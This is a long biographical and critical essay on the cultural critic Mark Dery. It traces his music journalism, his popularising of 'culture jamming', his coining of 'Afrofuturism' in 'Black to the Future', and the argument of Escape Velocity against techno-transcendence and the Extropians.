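# Mark Dery: A Critic of Cyberculture and American Technoculture

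## Music journalism and the route to technoculture, 1983 to 1993

Mark Dery (born 1959) is an American journalist and cultural critic who writes about media, technology and the odder parts of popular culture. He coined the word "Afrofuturism", did much to spread the term "culture jamming", and wrote *Escape Velocity* (1996), a critique of the belief that computers would free people from the body and from politics. People still read the work because Dery wrote it when enthusiasm for the digital revolution was near its height, and because he was close to the culture he criticized. He interviewed its artists, wrote for its magazines and shared many of its tastes.

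Dery came to technoculture through music journalism. *About Mark Dery*, the summary on his website, lists four books and teaching posts at New York University and Yale but omits the decade before them, much of which he spent interviewing musicians for trade magazines for guitarists and keyboard players.

### Cyberculture around 1990

"Cyberculture" covers the subcultures, art, writing and beliefs that grew up around computers and networks in the 1980s and 1990s. The broader term "technoculture" means the culture of a whole society, seen as both shaped by its technology and shaping it. An American in 1991 who had never used a modem was outside cyberculture, but watched the Gulf War through bomb-mounted cameras like everyone else, and so lived in a technoculture. Dery used "technoculture" critically when he described the information society as "an ever more intrusive, instrumental technoculture",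 a phrase the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink quoted back to him in the e-mail interview *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism* (1996).

Stevenson (2013), in *The web as exception*, defines cyberculture more narrowly as a utopian way of talking about new media, based on the idea that minds, bodies and societies are all fundamentally systems for exchanging information. A skeptic like Dery hardly belongs to cyberculture in that sense, though he plainly does in the broader one. He wrote for the magazine *Mondo 2000* in 1991, and he answered Lovink from an address on the WELL, a computer bulletin board that grew out of the circle around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the counterculture's guide to useful tools. Members dialed in by telephone and typed messages to one another, and some of them thought of the WELL as a place. John Perry Barlow, who wrote for *Mondo*, said in one exchange that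 it had "a spatiality which is non-physical". The Los Angeles Times reprinted that exchange in *The New Edge* in January 1992 as a sample of the magazine's conversation.

Cyberpunk began in fiction. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) pitted a hacker against corporations in a world of data called cyberspace, and "cyberpunk" became the label for Gibson and the writers around him. According to Maddox's *Cyberpunk in the '80s and '90s* (1992), they differed from older science fiction writers because they neither loved nor feared technology but went along with it. Reason's *High-Tech Romanticism* (1988) gave the price of the film rights to Gibson's book as $100,000 and noted that the movement had reached *Rolling Stone*, *Spin* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It also tied cyberpunk to the evolution of rock music, a year before Dery made a similar connection.

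*Mondo 2000* was a magazine about this mixture. Ken Goffman, a former punk singer who called himself R.U. Sirius, and Alison Kennedy, who called herself Queen Mu, launched it in 1989 and ran it from a mansion in Berkeley. In their first editorial they promised "radical assaults on the limits of biology, gravity and time". The Los Angeles Times reported that it was selling 50,000 copies at $5.95 after five issues, and Stevenson puts its peak at 100,000, in 1993. In 1992 the editors compiled a book from back issues, the *User's Guide*, arranged alphabetically from aphrodisiacs to zines. It covered brain implants, nanotechnology and virtual reality alongside hip-hop, house and industrial music, so a writer who knew about samplers already knew part of the subject.

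It is hard to tell how much of this the editors meant, and they liked it that way. They printed a hostile reviewer's line as a cover slogan. Goffman told the Los Angeles Times that everything they were interested in was "profoundly disturbing". The film scholar Vivian Sobchack still attacked the magazine's cult of virtual reality as escapism, in an essay first written in 1991. Dery called *Mondo* "by turns illuminating and infuriating" in *Escape Velocity*, as quoted by Stevenson.

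*Wired* appeared in 1993 and soon outgrew it, with a circulation of about 100,000 by the end of that year and 300,000 subscribers by 1996. It was glossier, had money from the publisher Condé Nast, and profiled engineers and entrepreneurs as the leaders of a revolution. Dery wrote for *Wired* and later attacked it. In February 1993, *Time* put cyberpunk on its cover, and *Cyberpunk!* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1993) presented it as the counterculture that came after the beatniks and the hippies. Gibson later wondered how alternative anything could be once it had been on the cover of *Time*.

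### Ten years of freelance work

Dery had by then been writing about music for a decade. Rock's Backpages' *Mark Dery*, his page in an online library of pop writing, lists 63 articles, 58 of them from 1983 to 1993. Of those 58, twelve ran in *Keyboard*, eight in *Guitar Player*, seven in *Elle*, four in the performance-art magazine *High Performance* and three in *The New York Times*. The rest appeared in publications such as *Creem*, *Frets*, *RIP* and *Spin*. These proportions are only rough because the list is incomplete and omits his best-known *Keyboard* story.

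Dery's earliest pieces are about composers and performance artists. In 1983, a year out of Occidental College, he interviewed Philip Glass for *High Performance*, and in 1984 he did the same with Steve Reich and Laurie Anderson. He then covered a wider range of musicians, including Billy Squier and David Lee Roth for *Winner*, Leonard Cohen for *Frets*, and the Meat Puppets for *Option*. He took some subjects with him from one kind of magazine to another. He wrote about Glenn Branca, who composed symphonies for electric guitars, in *High Performance* in 1985, *Mondo 2000* in 1991, and *Guitar Player* in 1992.

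*Keyboard* mattered most for what came later, because it covered new machines. The most important in these years was the sampler, which records any sound digitally and plays it back from a keyboard at any pitch. In July 1987 Dery wrote about the British group Coil in "The Darker Side of Sampling", which opens by crediting the band's Peter Christopherson with sampling before the verb existed. *Rap* (1988), a feature of nearly 10,000 words for the November issue, covered Afrika Bambaataa, Grandmaster Flash, Run-DMC and Stetsasonic. The line under its title, written by either Dery or an editor, describes "the raw power of cheap tech" crashing into "inner-city defiance and despair".

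Dery held on to the idea in that phrase for years. Rap producers used turntables, drum machines and samplers to make new records from pieces of other people's. In *Now Turning the Tables... the D.J. as Star* (1991), for *The New York Times*, Dery wrote about DJs who wanted musicians to accept the turntable as an instrument, though nobody had designed it as one. He also connected the practice to art history. *John Zorn, Scott Johnson, De La Soul, Negativland, The Beatnigs* (1989), written for *Elle*, starts with the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to a New York exhibition in 1917 under the name "R. Mutt". Dery got the term "culture jamming" from the collage band Negativland, one of the groups in that article.

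Dery's avant-garde comparisons sometimes fit the musicians awkwardly. In *Digital Underground, Coldcut and De La Soul Jam The Beat* (1991), he called the three acts' work "musique concrete for boomboxes", after the postwar French practice of composing with recorded sounds, and praised them for reconciling the avant-garde with Black street music, "perhaps unwittingly". The praise is a little condescending, because it leaves open whether the musicians knew what they were doing and judges their success by a standard from the concert hall.

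In the same month, March 1991, *Keyboard* published *Sun Ra* (1991), an article of about 3,000 words on a jazz bandleader who had just signed a major-label deal after fifty years in music. Sun Ra, born Herman Blount in Alabama in 1914, told audiences that he came from Saturn. He was also an early user of electric keyboards and synthesizers, which made him a relevant subject for a keyboard magazine. The recording of the interview, *AUDIO* (1991), lasts 94 minutes and covers Saturn, Egypt as a spiritual home, improvisation and the importance of discipline.

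In a single issue, Dery covered both Black musicians who were remaking pop with digital machines and Sun Ra, a Black musician who used outer space to describe where he came from. He did not yet have a word for what connected them; "Afrofuturism" came two years later. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, and it would be too simple to say he was already working toward it. But he had questioned Sun Ra about Saturn for an hour and a half, which few people writing about science fiction in 1991 had done.

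That summer, Dery touched on machines and the body in *Kraftwerk Redux* (1991), a short *New York Times* piece on the German electronic group who posed as robots. *Kraftwerk Redux* opens by predicting that the group will be first in line when someone needs volunteers for brain chips. Dery puts "the theory goes" before the claim that such chips will boost brainpower. Brain chips were a stock topic in *Mondo 2000* at the time, and Dery treated them here only as a joke. In October he published *Kraftwerk* (1991), an interview with the group's Ralf Hütter, in *Keyboard*. In *Escape Velocity* he gave the merging of bodies and machines the last and longest chapter.

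### The argument over "cyberpunk" rock

Dery brought most of this together in a *Keyboard* cover story of May 1989, "Cyberpunk: Riding the Shockwave with the Toxic Underground". He borrowed the novelists' label for a kind of rock that mixed synthesizers, industrial noise and science-fiction grime. In *Mainstreaming Cyberpunk*, an extract from *Escape Velocity*, he looked back on the label and found most of his later subjects in it: humans converging with machines, digital simulation displacing the evidence of the senses, and subcultures "misusing" high technology for pleasure or subversion. He also found an ambivalence left over from the 1960s, when people had seen the computer as both a means of liberation and a tool of control.

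Lewis Shiner, one of the original cyberpunk novelists, thought the label had been applied so widely that it no longer meant anything. In "Confessions of an Ex-Cyberpunk", a 1991 opinion piece for *The New York Times*, he complained that *Keyboard* was using it for avant-garde composers and Clifford Stoll's bestseller *The Cuckoo's Egg* for computer criminals. In his view, the early fiction had shown people on the margins of society subverting high technology "for profit or just for fun", while the mass-market version offered power fantasies and a faith that engineering would fix economic and moral problems.

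Dery quoted the complaint at length and did not retract the word. He conceded that Billy Idol's 1993 album *Cyberpunk*, which was full of clichés, confirmed Shiner's worst suspicions. Shiner's objection is hard to answer in Idol's case, but it is weaker against the *Keyboard* story, because a band that uses a sampler in ways its manufacturer never intended comes close to Shiner's own description of what the fiction was about. Shiner also seems to have been unsure whom he was objecting to, since he named avant-garde composers in the *Times* and "guys in black leather" in a remark that Dery quotes.

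In 1996 Lovink asked how cyberpunk could descend from 1970s punk, which he said had no relationship to technology. Dery answered that the two shared a romance with urban decay, a deadpan manner and a belief in the subversive use of "refunctioned rubbish", meaning the leftovers of consumer culture, science and industry. He cited a former writer for *Punk* magazine, who remembered the music as a way of saying yes to plastic, junk food and advertising. Dery's answer explains a shared sensibility but covers technology less, though that was Lovink's question. In their use of machines, the rap producers of 1988 are better ancestors of cyberpunk than the Ramones.

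### Leaving music

Dery explains the change of subject in a note that introduces his articles on Rock's Backpages. Through the 1980s he wrote essays for art magazines on people like the video artist Nam June Paik. He also wrote what he calls "hackwork" for the music press, citing a story on black metal for *Hard Rock Video*. The artists and composers he interviewed in downtown New York led him to British cultural studies and French postmodern theory. He names Dick Hebdige, who studied how young people's subcultures use style, and Jean Baudrillard, who argued that media images had replaced the reality they were supposed to depict. He took the work of both as permission to mix high culture with low. He had already seen the rock critics Greil Marcus and Lester Bangs do something similar, and he asked himself why he couldn't do in rock criticism what Laurie Anderson and John Zorn were doing in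 music.

Dery says he left for the arts-and-culture beat because most rock magazines were "deeply hostile" to the experiment. He dismisses the old articles that came out of it as "fossil specimens of evolutionary dead-ends".

That story oversimplifies what happened. *Keyboard*, a trade magazine, gave Dery 10,000 words on rap and a cover story on cyberpunk, and an art magazine in 1988 might not have done either. He also left gradually. He wrote for *Keyboard* about the singer Diamanda Galás in August 1992 and contributed an overview of techno in April 1993. By then he had been publishing on media pranks and machine art for a couple of years.

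Dery's *Simulator Sickness and Spectacular Destruction*, written for the 1992 program of an Austrian arts festival, is a good example of the new work. It is about Survival Research Laboratories, a San Francisco group that Mark Pauline formed in 1978 to stage battles between large, loud, dangerous machines. Dery first discusses the shrinking of the Strategic Air Command, the headquarters of the American nuclear force, and then traces the spread of military technology into malls, where customers were paying to fight in virtual-reality games descended from an Air Force flight simulator. The military had also borrowed from arcades, training recruits at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on a version of an arcade tank game in the early 1980s. Dery argues that by 1991, when Americans watched bombs hit their targets on the evening news, war and entertainment had become hard to tell apart.

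Dery borrows the term "simulator sickness", the nausea people feel when they see movement that their inner ear does not sense. He thinks some Americans went through a social version of it during the Gulf War. He has little evidence for this beyond the similarity of the images, and no viewer testifies to feeling it. The machines built by Pauline's group support his case better. Shortly after the war, the group built an air gun with two video cameras on the barrel. The operator wore a viewfinder over each eye, and the barrel turned when he turned his head. Pauline said it felt like "riding on top of the missile". At shows, the group put the same picture on a large screen near the audience, who stood in the smoke and saw the target much as they had seen targets in Iraq.

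Dery never quite decides whether the shows criticize military technology or just enjoy it. He writes that they do not so much critique our relationship with technology as "crystallize" it, but a little later he allows that they can be read as a critique of "military state capitalism". Pauline did not settle the question, since he preferred audiences to draw their own conclusions. (When *Time* covered cyberpunk the following winter, it used Pauline as its example of a real person trying to live the cyberpunk life.) Dery borrows from Baudrillard and Paul Virilio, the French writer on war and speed, but calls their prose "overwrought" in the same sentence. The essay sets Virilio beside the demolition derby, and Walter Benjamin beside Slim Pickens riding an H-bomb in *Dr. Strangelove*, which is roughly the kind of writing Dery says the rock magazines would not let him do.

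## Culture jamming, Afrofuturism and Flame Wars, 1990 to 1994

Before he wrote about Pauline's machines, Dery had introduced readers of *The New York Times* to the phrase "culture jamming", which he had borrowed. His December 1990 article for the paper, "The Merry Pranksters and the Art of the Hoax", used it to describe altering billboards and fooling reporters as a form of protest. Three years later he coined the word "Afrofuturism" in "Black to the Future". Other people have since used both terms well beyond what he meant by them.

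### Culture jamming

Dery popularized the phrase "culture jamming" and supplied a theory for it, but it came from the band Negativland. In his introduction to a 2010 reprint of *Culture Jamming* (1993), he traces it to *JamCon '84*, a cassette on which the band talked about "cultural jamming". On citizens' band radio, "jamming" meant breaking into other users' conversations with obscenities or noise. Negativland applied the word to altered billboards, which could make a passer-by think about what the original advertiser was trying to do. Dery shortened "cultural" to "culture" and, by his own account, was the first to use the phrase in the mainstream press.

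Dery's examples of culture jamming in 1990 were Negativland, the hoaxer Joey Skaggs, the poster artist Robbie Conal, the billboard parodist Jerry Johnson, and Ivan Stang of the Church of the SubGenius, a joke religion. Dery credited them with exposing how corporations and politicians "use the media as a tool of behavior modification". In 1991 he began writing about culture jamming for *Adbusters*, a Canadian anti-consumerist magazine, and he introduced its editor, Kalle Lasn, to the term.

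Dery made the full argument in a 1993 pamphlet, *Culture Jamming*, which he later revised. He starts with television, which 98 percent of American households owned and kept on for about seven hours a day. Fewer and fewer companies controlled the programming. Ronald Reagan's advisers had learned to stage events so attractive that the networks felt obliged to show them. In one poll during the Gulf War, 57 percent of respondents wanted the military to have more control over war reporting, rather than leaving the decisions to news organizations. So Dery's complaint is partly about the audience, which "demanded the right not to know".

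Dery takes from Baudrillard the diagnosis that images now refer only to themselves, like Main Street in Disneyland, a careful copy of a small town that never existed. For a remedy, he draws on the Italian writer Umberto Eco, who had proposed "semiological guerrilla warfare" on the grounds that people keep some freedom to interpret the messages they receive. He also draws on Stuart Ewen, a critic of consumer culture, who argued that images had become the main form of public address while schools taught almost nothing about reading them. Another source is Roland Barthes, the French theorist who used semiotics, the study of signs, to show how the conventions of powerful groups come to look natural and universal.

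In Dery's definition, culture jammers put this into practice, whether or not they have read any of it. They "introduce noise into the signal as it passes from transmitter to receiver", so that an advertisement or a newscast takes on a meaning its makers did not intend. They target a technoculture that manufactures consent by manipulating symbols.

Skaggs is Dery's purest example. In 1976 Skaggs advertised a brothel for dogs. The ASPCA, an animal-welfare charity, was outraged, and ABC broadcast a segment that later received an Emmy nomination. Skaggs told Dery that he gets an out-of-state newspaper to run a story without checking it, then mails photocopies of the clipping to other journalists, who assume somebody else has done the research. Afterward he calls a press conference and confesses. He considers this the important part, because a hoax draws reporters who would never come to hear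 him talk about propaganda.

Dery's other main example is the altered billboard. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, San Francisco's Billboard Liberation Front changed a radio station's slogan from "Hits Happen. New X-100" to "Shit Happens — New Exxon".

Neither example fits Baudrillard's theory very well. If images no longer refer to anything, Skaggs has nothing to confess, and the Exxon joke depends on a tanker having really spilled oil. Dery partly recognizes this. He writes that jammers intuitively refuse Baudrillard's withdrawal from politics, but he keeps the diagnosis that led Baudrillard to withdraw.

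The category is also very loose, and it is hard to think of a protest against television that it would exclude. Dery calls it "elastic" and includes hackers who expose wrongdoing, women who wrote erotic stories about Kirk and Spock, public-access television, and cultural studies done outside universities.

The pamphlet ends more hopefully than Dery's later reputation would suggest. He describes the computer bulletin board as a "first, faltering step" toward a democratic mass medium, since any subscriber could start a discussion or answer one. He concedes that women and people of color were badly underrepresented and that many people could not afford to join. He also quotes the anarchist writer Hakim Bey, who thought computer networks had so far produced hobbyists and no gain in liberty, but Dery still considers the networks a great improvement on television.

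### Dery's doubts about jamming

By 1996 Dery was less sure. When Lovink remarked that there was not much jamming going on in cyberculture, Dery replied that "symbolic resistance is just that: symbolic". He thought it gave up the larger cultural ground for small gestures, which consumer capitalism then appropriated "with alarming speed". Cyberpunk's admirers had made a slogan of Gibson's line that the street finds its own uses for things, and Dery countered that "the strip mall finds its own uses for things, too". He compared such gestures with the paper-and-bamboo firebombs that Japan floated toward American forests in the Second World War while the United States was dropping atomic bombs. He did not conclude that people should give up, and he was just as impatient with critics who saw only domination in cyberculture.

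The example of *Adbusters* confirmed Dery's point about absorption. By 2010 he was quoting with approval an essay by Carrie McLaren on the magazine's merchandise, which included a $35 culture jammer's toolbox, a $15 set of posters and postcards, and a $13 calendar. McLaren concluded that Lasn had created one more brand. Dery was not a neutral judge, since he also complained that Lasn neglected to credit him in interviews, but the prices support McLaren's conclusion. Advertisers had meanwhile taken up the jammers' methods to ambush consumers.

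In the same introduction Dery raised a more serious worry, asking whether jamming had always been a "socially sanctioned release valve", like the medieval Feast of Fools, letting off anger that might otherwise have gone into politics. He left the question open. Some of his own cases from 1993 count against the idea, which seems to fit best when jammers have no specific goal. The graphics collective Gran Fury, which ran a parody of a Benetton advertisement on buses in New York and San Francisco, came out of the AIDS campaign ACT UP, and its posters accompanied the protests. In Chicago the Reverend Michael Pfleger's group defaced about 1,000 cigarette and alcohol billboards in 1990, prompted by a concrete problem with drugs.

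The term stayed in use without much help from Dery, who had popularized it. *Culture Jamming*, a University of Washington resource page, describes his pamphlet as a manifesto for many jammers, though it dates the work to 1999. It also recounts how Jonah Peretti ordered customized Nike shoes bearing the word "sweatshop" and shared the resulting e-mail exchange, which reached perhaps a million people. In 1993, Dery had hoped networks would be used in much this way. Peretti later co-founded BuzzFeed, which is close to what Dery feared in 1996. An academic anthology edited by DeLaure and Fink, also titled *Culture Jamming*, followed in 2017. It includes a foreword by Dery and a chapter titled "Co-Opting the Culture Jammers".

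### Flame Wars

"Black to the Future" first appeared in the fall of 1993 in *Flame Wars* (1993), an issue of the academic journal *South Atlantic Quarterly* that Dery edited. Duke University Press published an expanded version as a book, *Flame Wars* (1994), in December 1994. Writers therefore date the word "Afrofuturism" to either 1993 or 1994, but 1993 is correct.

A flame war is an abusive argument on an electronic bulletin board, but the collection covers much more, including Sobchack's attack on *Mondo 2000*, Erik Davis on magic and information, a chapter of Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners*, Gareth Branwyn on online sex, and Mark Pauline on a performance in Austria. Peter Schwenger writes about "Agrippa", a text by Gibson on a disk that destroyed itself after one reading. The book's main addition was Julian Dibbell's "A Rape in Cyberspace", about a text-based online world whose users had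 to decide what to do after one player made his character sexually assault others.

Dery's own page for *Flame Wars* quotes Veronica Hollinger's review in *Science-Fiction Studies*. Hollinger liked the attention to gender in essays by Anne Balsamo, Claudia Springer and others, but she liked Dery's interviews even more. The interviews have lasted better than anything else in the book, except perhaps Dibbell's essay.

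### "Black to the Future"

The piece consists of a short introductory essay by Dery and three interviews, with the novelist Samuel R. Delany, the *Village Voice* critic Greg Tate, and Tricia Rose, a scholar at New York University who was writing a book on rap. The Brazilian magazine *Ponto Virgulina* (2020) translated all of it into Portuguese for an issue on Afrofuturism.

Dery opens by asking why "so few African-Americans write science fiction". He could name only four who wrote within the genre: Delany, Octavia Butler, Steve Barnes and Charles Saunders. He found this strange because the genre is about encounters with aliens, and African-Americans are "the descendants of alien abductees", a phrase that Okoye also takes as a starting point in *There Are Black People in the Future*. Others had used technology on African-Americans' bodies, from branding irons to the Tuskegee experiment, in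 which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated to study it.

Dery then defined Afrofuturism as "speculative fiction that treats African-American themes and addresses African-American concerns" within twentieth-century technoculture and, more generally, as "African-American signification that appropriates images of technology and a prosthetically enhanced future". He offered the word "for want of a better term". *Afrofuturism, Africanfuturism, and the Language of Black Speculative Literature*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes his definition.

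Slavery had deliberately erased a people's past, and they had spent their energies looking for traces of that past. Dery immediately asked whether they could also imagine futures, and whether white technocrats, futurologists and set designers had already taken possession of the future. He looked outside the novel and found Afrofuturism in Jimi Hendrix's *Electric Ladyland*, Jean-Michel Basquiat's paintings, the dub reggae of Lee "Scratch" Perry, and the music of Sun Ra, whom he had interviewed two years before. He spent two paragraphs on *Icon*, a comic in which an alien's escape pod lands in a cotton field in 1839. The alien takes the form of a Black baby, and an enslaved woman brings him up. He is still alive in the present, working as a conservative lawyer, when a teenage girl from a poor neighborhood persuades him to use his powers for people like her.

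Two of Dery's film examples, *The Brother from Another Planet* and *Born in Flames*, had white directors. His definition of Afrofuturism as "speculative fiction that treats African-American themes" allows for this because it doesn't specify the creator's race, although most people who use the word now would specify it.

#### Delany

Delany partly agreed that the scarcity of Black science fiction writers was puzzling. He argued that the genre's dials and flashing lights had worked as a social sign, like a notice on a boys' clubhouse telling girls, Black and Hispanic people and the poor to stay away. A genre needs readers before it can have writers, and judging by the faces Delany saw at conventions, science fiction had now gained Black readers. He too wondered where the new Black writers were.

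Delany argued that images of the future were scarce because slaveholders had destroyed the images of the past. They split up people who shared a language, sold children away from their parents, and got rid of the records. His grandfather was born into slavery in Georgia and became a bishop, but never knew where in Africa the family came from.

Dery pressed Delany on why high technology should put off young Black people who, in 1993, lived among beepers, samplers and video games. Delany answered that a matte black plastic box means something quite different from a gleaming control panel. A clever teenager in the 1940s could open a radio and repair it, but nobody could repair a chip. He also thought the question celebrated consumer goods, and warned that distributing gadgets is not the same as distributing wealth, or knowledge of how the gadgets are made. He said scratching and sampling had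 begun as deliberate misuse of equipment. Dery had been making much the same point about rap since 1988, but Delany made it with more anger and less admiration for the equipment.

Dery and Delany disagreed most sharply over *Neuromancer*. Dery, who described himself as "a white reader," admired the Rastafarians in Gibson's orbiting colony as improvisers who had built a home out of space junk. Delany, reading as a Black reader, noted that the Rastas have shrunken hearts and brittle bones, that no women appear among them, and that an artificial intelligence imitates their music so well that it can get them to do whatever it wants. Gibson gives them about three pages. Delany considered the novel extraordinary and its author a friend, but he would not treat this portrayal as a breakthrough. He recommended other white writers who had done better, then said that the first place to look was the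 work of Black writers.

Delany was equally hard on the slogan about the street, which Dery had quoted approvingly in the introduction. He thought that people who took it out of context lost its irony and the rage behind that irony, and that repeating it with a wry smile in the ruins left by the 1992 Los Angeles riots would be lunacy. When Dery reversed the slogan for Lovink three years later, he was worried about shopping malls, a milder objection than Delany's.

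#### Tate

Tate rejected the premise. He had read science fiction since he was about twelve, knew many Black people who did, and estimated that a quarter of comics readers were Black. He argued that Black fiction since Richard Wright had always contained some fantasy, horror and science fiction, citing Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man*, the Nigerian writer Amos Tutuola, and Ishmael Reed's novels, in which ancestral and future time coexist. He also rejected Delany's image of the clubhouse sign, noting that Black and Latino teenagers had filled the arcades of Times Square. He did grant that Delany and Butler were unusual in choosing to write science fiction itself, and that most Black novelists placed themselves in the tradition of Ellison, Baldwin and Toni Morrison.

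Tate's own thesis became one of the field's central ideas. He argued that Black people in America live the estrangement that science-fiction writers imagine. But he did not want Black experience to become raw material that only science fiction could explain, and he thought Black literature and science fiction could each help readers understand the other. When Dery compared the charms of blues and voodoo with data gloves, the devices used to control virtual reality, Tate told him he had the order backwards. In Tate's view, speculation about the unknowable went back to the Egyptians, and science fiction was a late, rationalist version of it.

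Dery's last worry was that honoring ancestors while pursuing the newest machines might split hip-hop apart. Tate answered that one can look backward and forward at the same time.

#### Rose

Dery asked Rose why Kraftwerk, a band with no funk, had mattered so much to Black dance music. Afrika Bambaataa had built "Planet Rock" (1982) on one of their tracks. Rose said that part of the appeal was admiration for people who had mastered technology. But she thought Bambaataa's generation also recognized themselves in the robot, because the economy already valued them for little besides their labor. Industrial jobs were disappearing from American cities when the record came out. In Rose's view, playing the robot on purpose was a way to take a role that others had forced on them and learn to use it.

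She resisted the assumption behind several of the questions, that funk and machinery are opposed. She pointed out that blues musicians had used the most advanced equipment they could get, and she called the idea of a pure, rural Black creativity that machines later spoiled largely a white fantasy. She thought that whether technology liberated people depended on who used it and to what effect. She applied the same test to the cyborg, the hybrid of human and machine in which some feminists saw an escape from old categories. The image bothered her less than the fact that an average young woman could hardly imagine taking up that much room in the world.

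Together, the interviews do much to undermine Dery's opening question. He published these challenges and called his own part a hesitant first step.

### What became of the word

Critics had been working on the subject before Dery named it. Monoskop's *Afrofuturism* quotes the British writer Kodwo Eshun, who credits Dery with the word but begins the history with the journalist Mark Sinker. Sinker began writing about Black science fiction in 1992, after a trip to the United States where he talked to Tate. Tate had already linked science fiction and Black music in his review "Yo Hermeneutics". Dery quotes Tate on the graffiti artist Rammellzee in his introduction and on Delany's novels in the first interview, so he knew some of this work. Dery contributed the name and a set of interviews that brought together three people with different views of the subject.

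Others developed Afrofuturism into a field. In 1999 Alondra Nelson, then a graduate student, started an e-mail discussion list that, according to Rollefson, took its name from Dery's term. In *Afrofuturism Unbound*, van Veen (2013) credits the musician Paul D. Miller as co-founder. Eshun's *More Brilliant Than the Sun* (1998) treated records as a kind of science fiction, which shifted attention away from novels and from the question of why there were so few.

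Nelson also changed the question, in a 2002 introduction to a journal issue on Afrofuturism. Popular writing at the time claimed either that the network would make race irrelevant or that a "digital divide" was leaving Black people behind. Nelson argued that both stories treated race as a liability. She also objected that theorists presented the splitting of the self into many selves online as new, when W. E. B. Du Bois had described Black Americans' "double consciousness" about a century earlier. This is a stronger criticism of 1990s cyberculture than anything in Dery's introduction, because it identifies work that the enthusiasts had failed to read.

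The objection to Dery himself is that a white critic named and framed a Black tradition. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* introduces him as "a white American critic". Love (2019), in *Science Fiction Visionary Samuel R. Delany on Music, Race and Memory*, complains more generally that Black artists created Afrofuturism's signs, while in many cases "the white hipster class studying them" did the defining. Wark (2015), a friend of Dery's, allowed in *Afrofuturism and Acceleration* that some of the most interesting artists might refuse the label.

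Dery's framing deserves criticism more than the term Afrofuturism does. He began by asking why there were so few Black science fiction writers, whereas a Black critic who had read what Tate had would probably have begun with an existing Black tradition. In his defense, most of the piece consists of Black writers telling him about that tradition. Delany even addressed Dery's whiteness directly, borrowing from James Baldwin the idea that society had only persuaded Dery he was "white".

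Dery returned to the subject in a later interview with Black(s) to the Future, *The Misleading Promises of One Obvious Bright Future*. When asked whether Africa's growing population and rising life expectancy called for a new definition, with the conquest of space to follow, he began by challenging the question's assumptions.

Dery's definition, which uses the word "African-American" three times, has also drawn an objection about geography. The Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor, whose fiction is often set in Africa, proposed "Africanfuturism" as a separate term for science fiction that is rooted in African history and points of view and need not center the West. *Afrofuturism*, an entry in Fancyclopedia 3, a reference work by science-fiction fans, now lists "Africanfuturism" as a related term for writers from Africa.

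Afrofuturism still has no settled definition. Mudede (2026), in *Neptune Frost and the Final Future of Afrofuturism*, credits John Akomfrah's documentary *The Last Angel of History* (1996), rather than Dery's essay, with codifying the idea, and calls the resulting definition "a loose bag". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Afrofuturism*, updated in October 2025, credits Dery with the word but defines it as a treatment of the African diaspora that may draw on fantasy and magic realism as well as science fiction, "as seen from a Black cultural viewpoint". It also includes older writers such as George S. Schuyler, whom readers have adopted in retrospect. Technology was essential to Dery's definition but is now optional. Ellison, Reed and Tutuola, the writers Tate named when he disputed the question in 1993, fit the current definition more easily than Dery's.

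## Escape Velocity and the critique of techno-transcendence, 1993 to 1998

After *Flame Wars*, Dery wrote *Escape Velocity*, a book about cyberculture that Grove published in the United States in February 1996 and Hodder & Stoughton published in Britain that April. Escape velocity is the speed a rocket needs to break free of the Earth's gravity. Dery used the phrase for a claim he heard all over computer culture, that technology was about to free people from their bodies and their problems. Kirkus Reviews quoted his remark that this rhetoric "seduces us with its promise of a deliverance from human history".

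The book opens with "cyberdelia", the mixture of computing and 1960s mysticism that Dery found in *Mondo 2000* and among pagans who held rituals on bulletin boards. Dery then reworks his *Keyboard* argument about cyberpunk and rock. Two chapters on art cover Pauline's machines and performers who wired themselves to equipment, especially the Australian artist Stelarc. A chapter on sex covers online swingers, pornography and the innuendo in words like "joystick". The last chapter is about the cyborg body, from prosthetics to the *Terminator* films, and ends with people who expected to live without bodies.

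### Posthumanism, uploading and the Extropians

Dery uses "posthumanism" to mean the belief that humans will merge with machines or give way to them, and most people who hold it look forward to the event. Its most literal form is mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which writers in the 1990s usually called "downloading". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *Mind Children* (1988). In his scenario, as Salon (1999) summarized it, robot surgeons "puree human brains" and load the contents into computers and space-traveling robots. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes the next stage, in which post-biological people, whom Moravec called "Exes", would live in space in bodies like giant branching bushes, with trillions of atom-sized fingers.

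The Extropians built a movement on such hopes. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who had argued with several of them, tells their history in *The Extropian Creed*. Max More, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and a friend known as T.O. Morrow printed 50 copies of the first *Extropy* magazine in 1988. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and stood for the values of people who wanted "to overcome human limits through technology". Most Extropians also wanted little or no government, and their doctrine stated that nobody could be a socialist Extropian. Goertzel left their e-mail list when his thirty free days ended and he would have had to pay, though he was impressed that the fee was consistent with their politics.

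### The theology of the ejector seat

Dery's argument starts with the language people used. In a passage that Howard Rheingold quotes in his review, *Escape Velocity*, Dery says that two old traditions were converging as the millennium approached. One is what the historian Leo Marx called "the rhetoric of the technological sublime", praise of progress that dismisses every misgiving. The other is eschatology, the belief that history is moving toward a final event. Dery finds it in the Second Coming, capitalism's never-ending progress and Marxism's promised victory of the workers. Together, the two traditions produce techno-transcendence, the hope that technology will let people escape the body, death, the Earth or politics.

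Dery called this "a theology of the ejector seat", and counted among its theologians Moravec, the nanotechnology promoter Eric Drexler, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He read uploading as a technological version of the Rapture, in which born-again Christians expect to rise into the clouds. He gave the most attention to Terence McKenna, who wrote about hallucinogens and whom he thought far more original than the other prophets. McKenna believed that mushrooms had given early humans language, and that history was being drawn toward a "transcendental object at the end of time". Dery told Lovink that the first idea was the story of the Fall and the second was the Book of Revelation. In this reading, McKenna's visions of geometric spaces made of light corresponded to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus.

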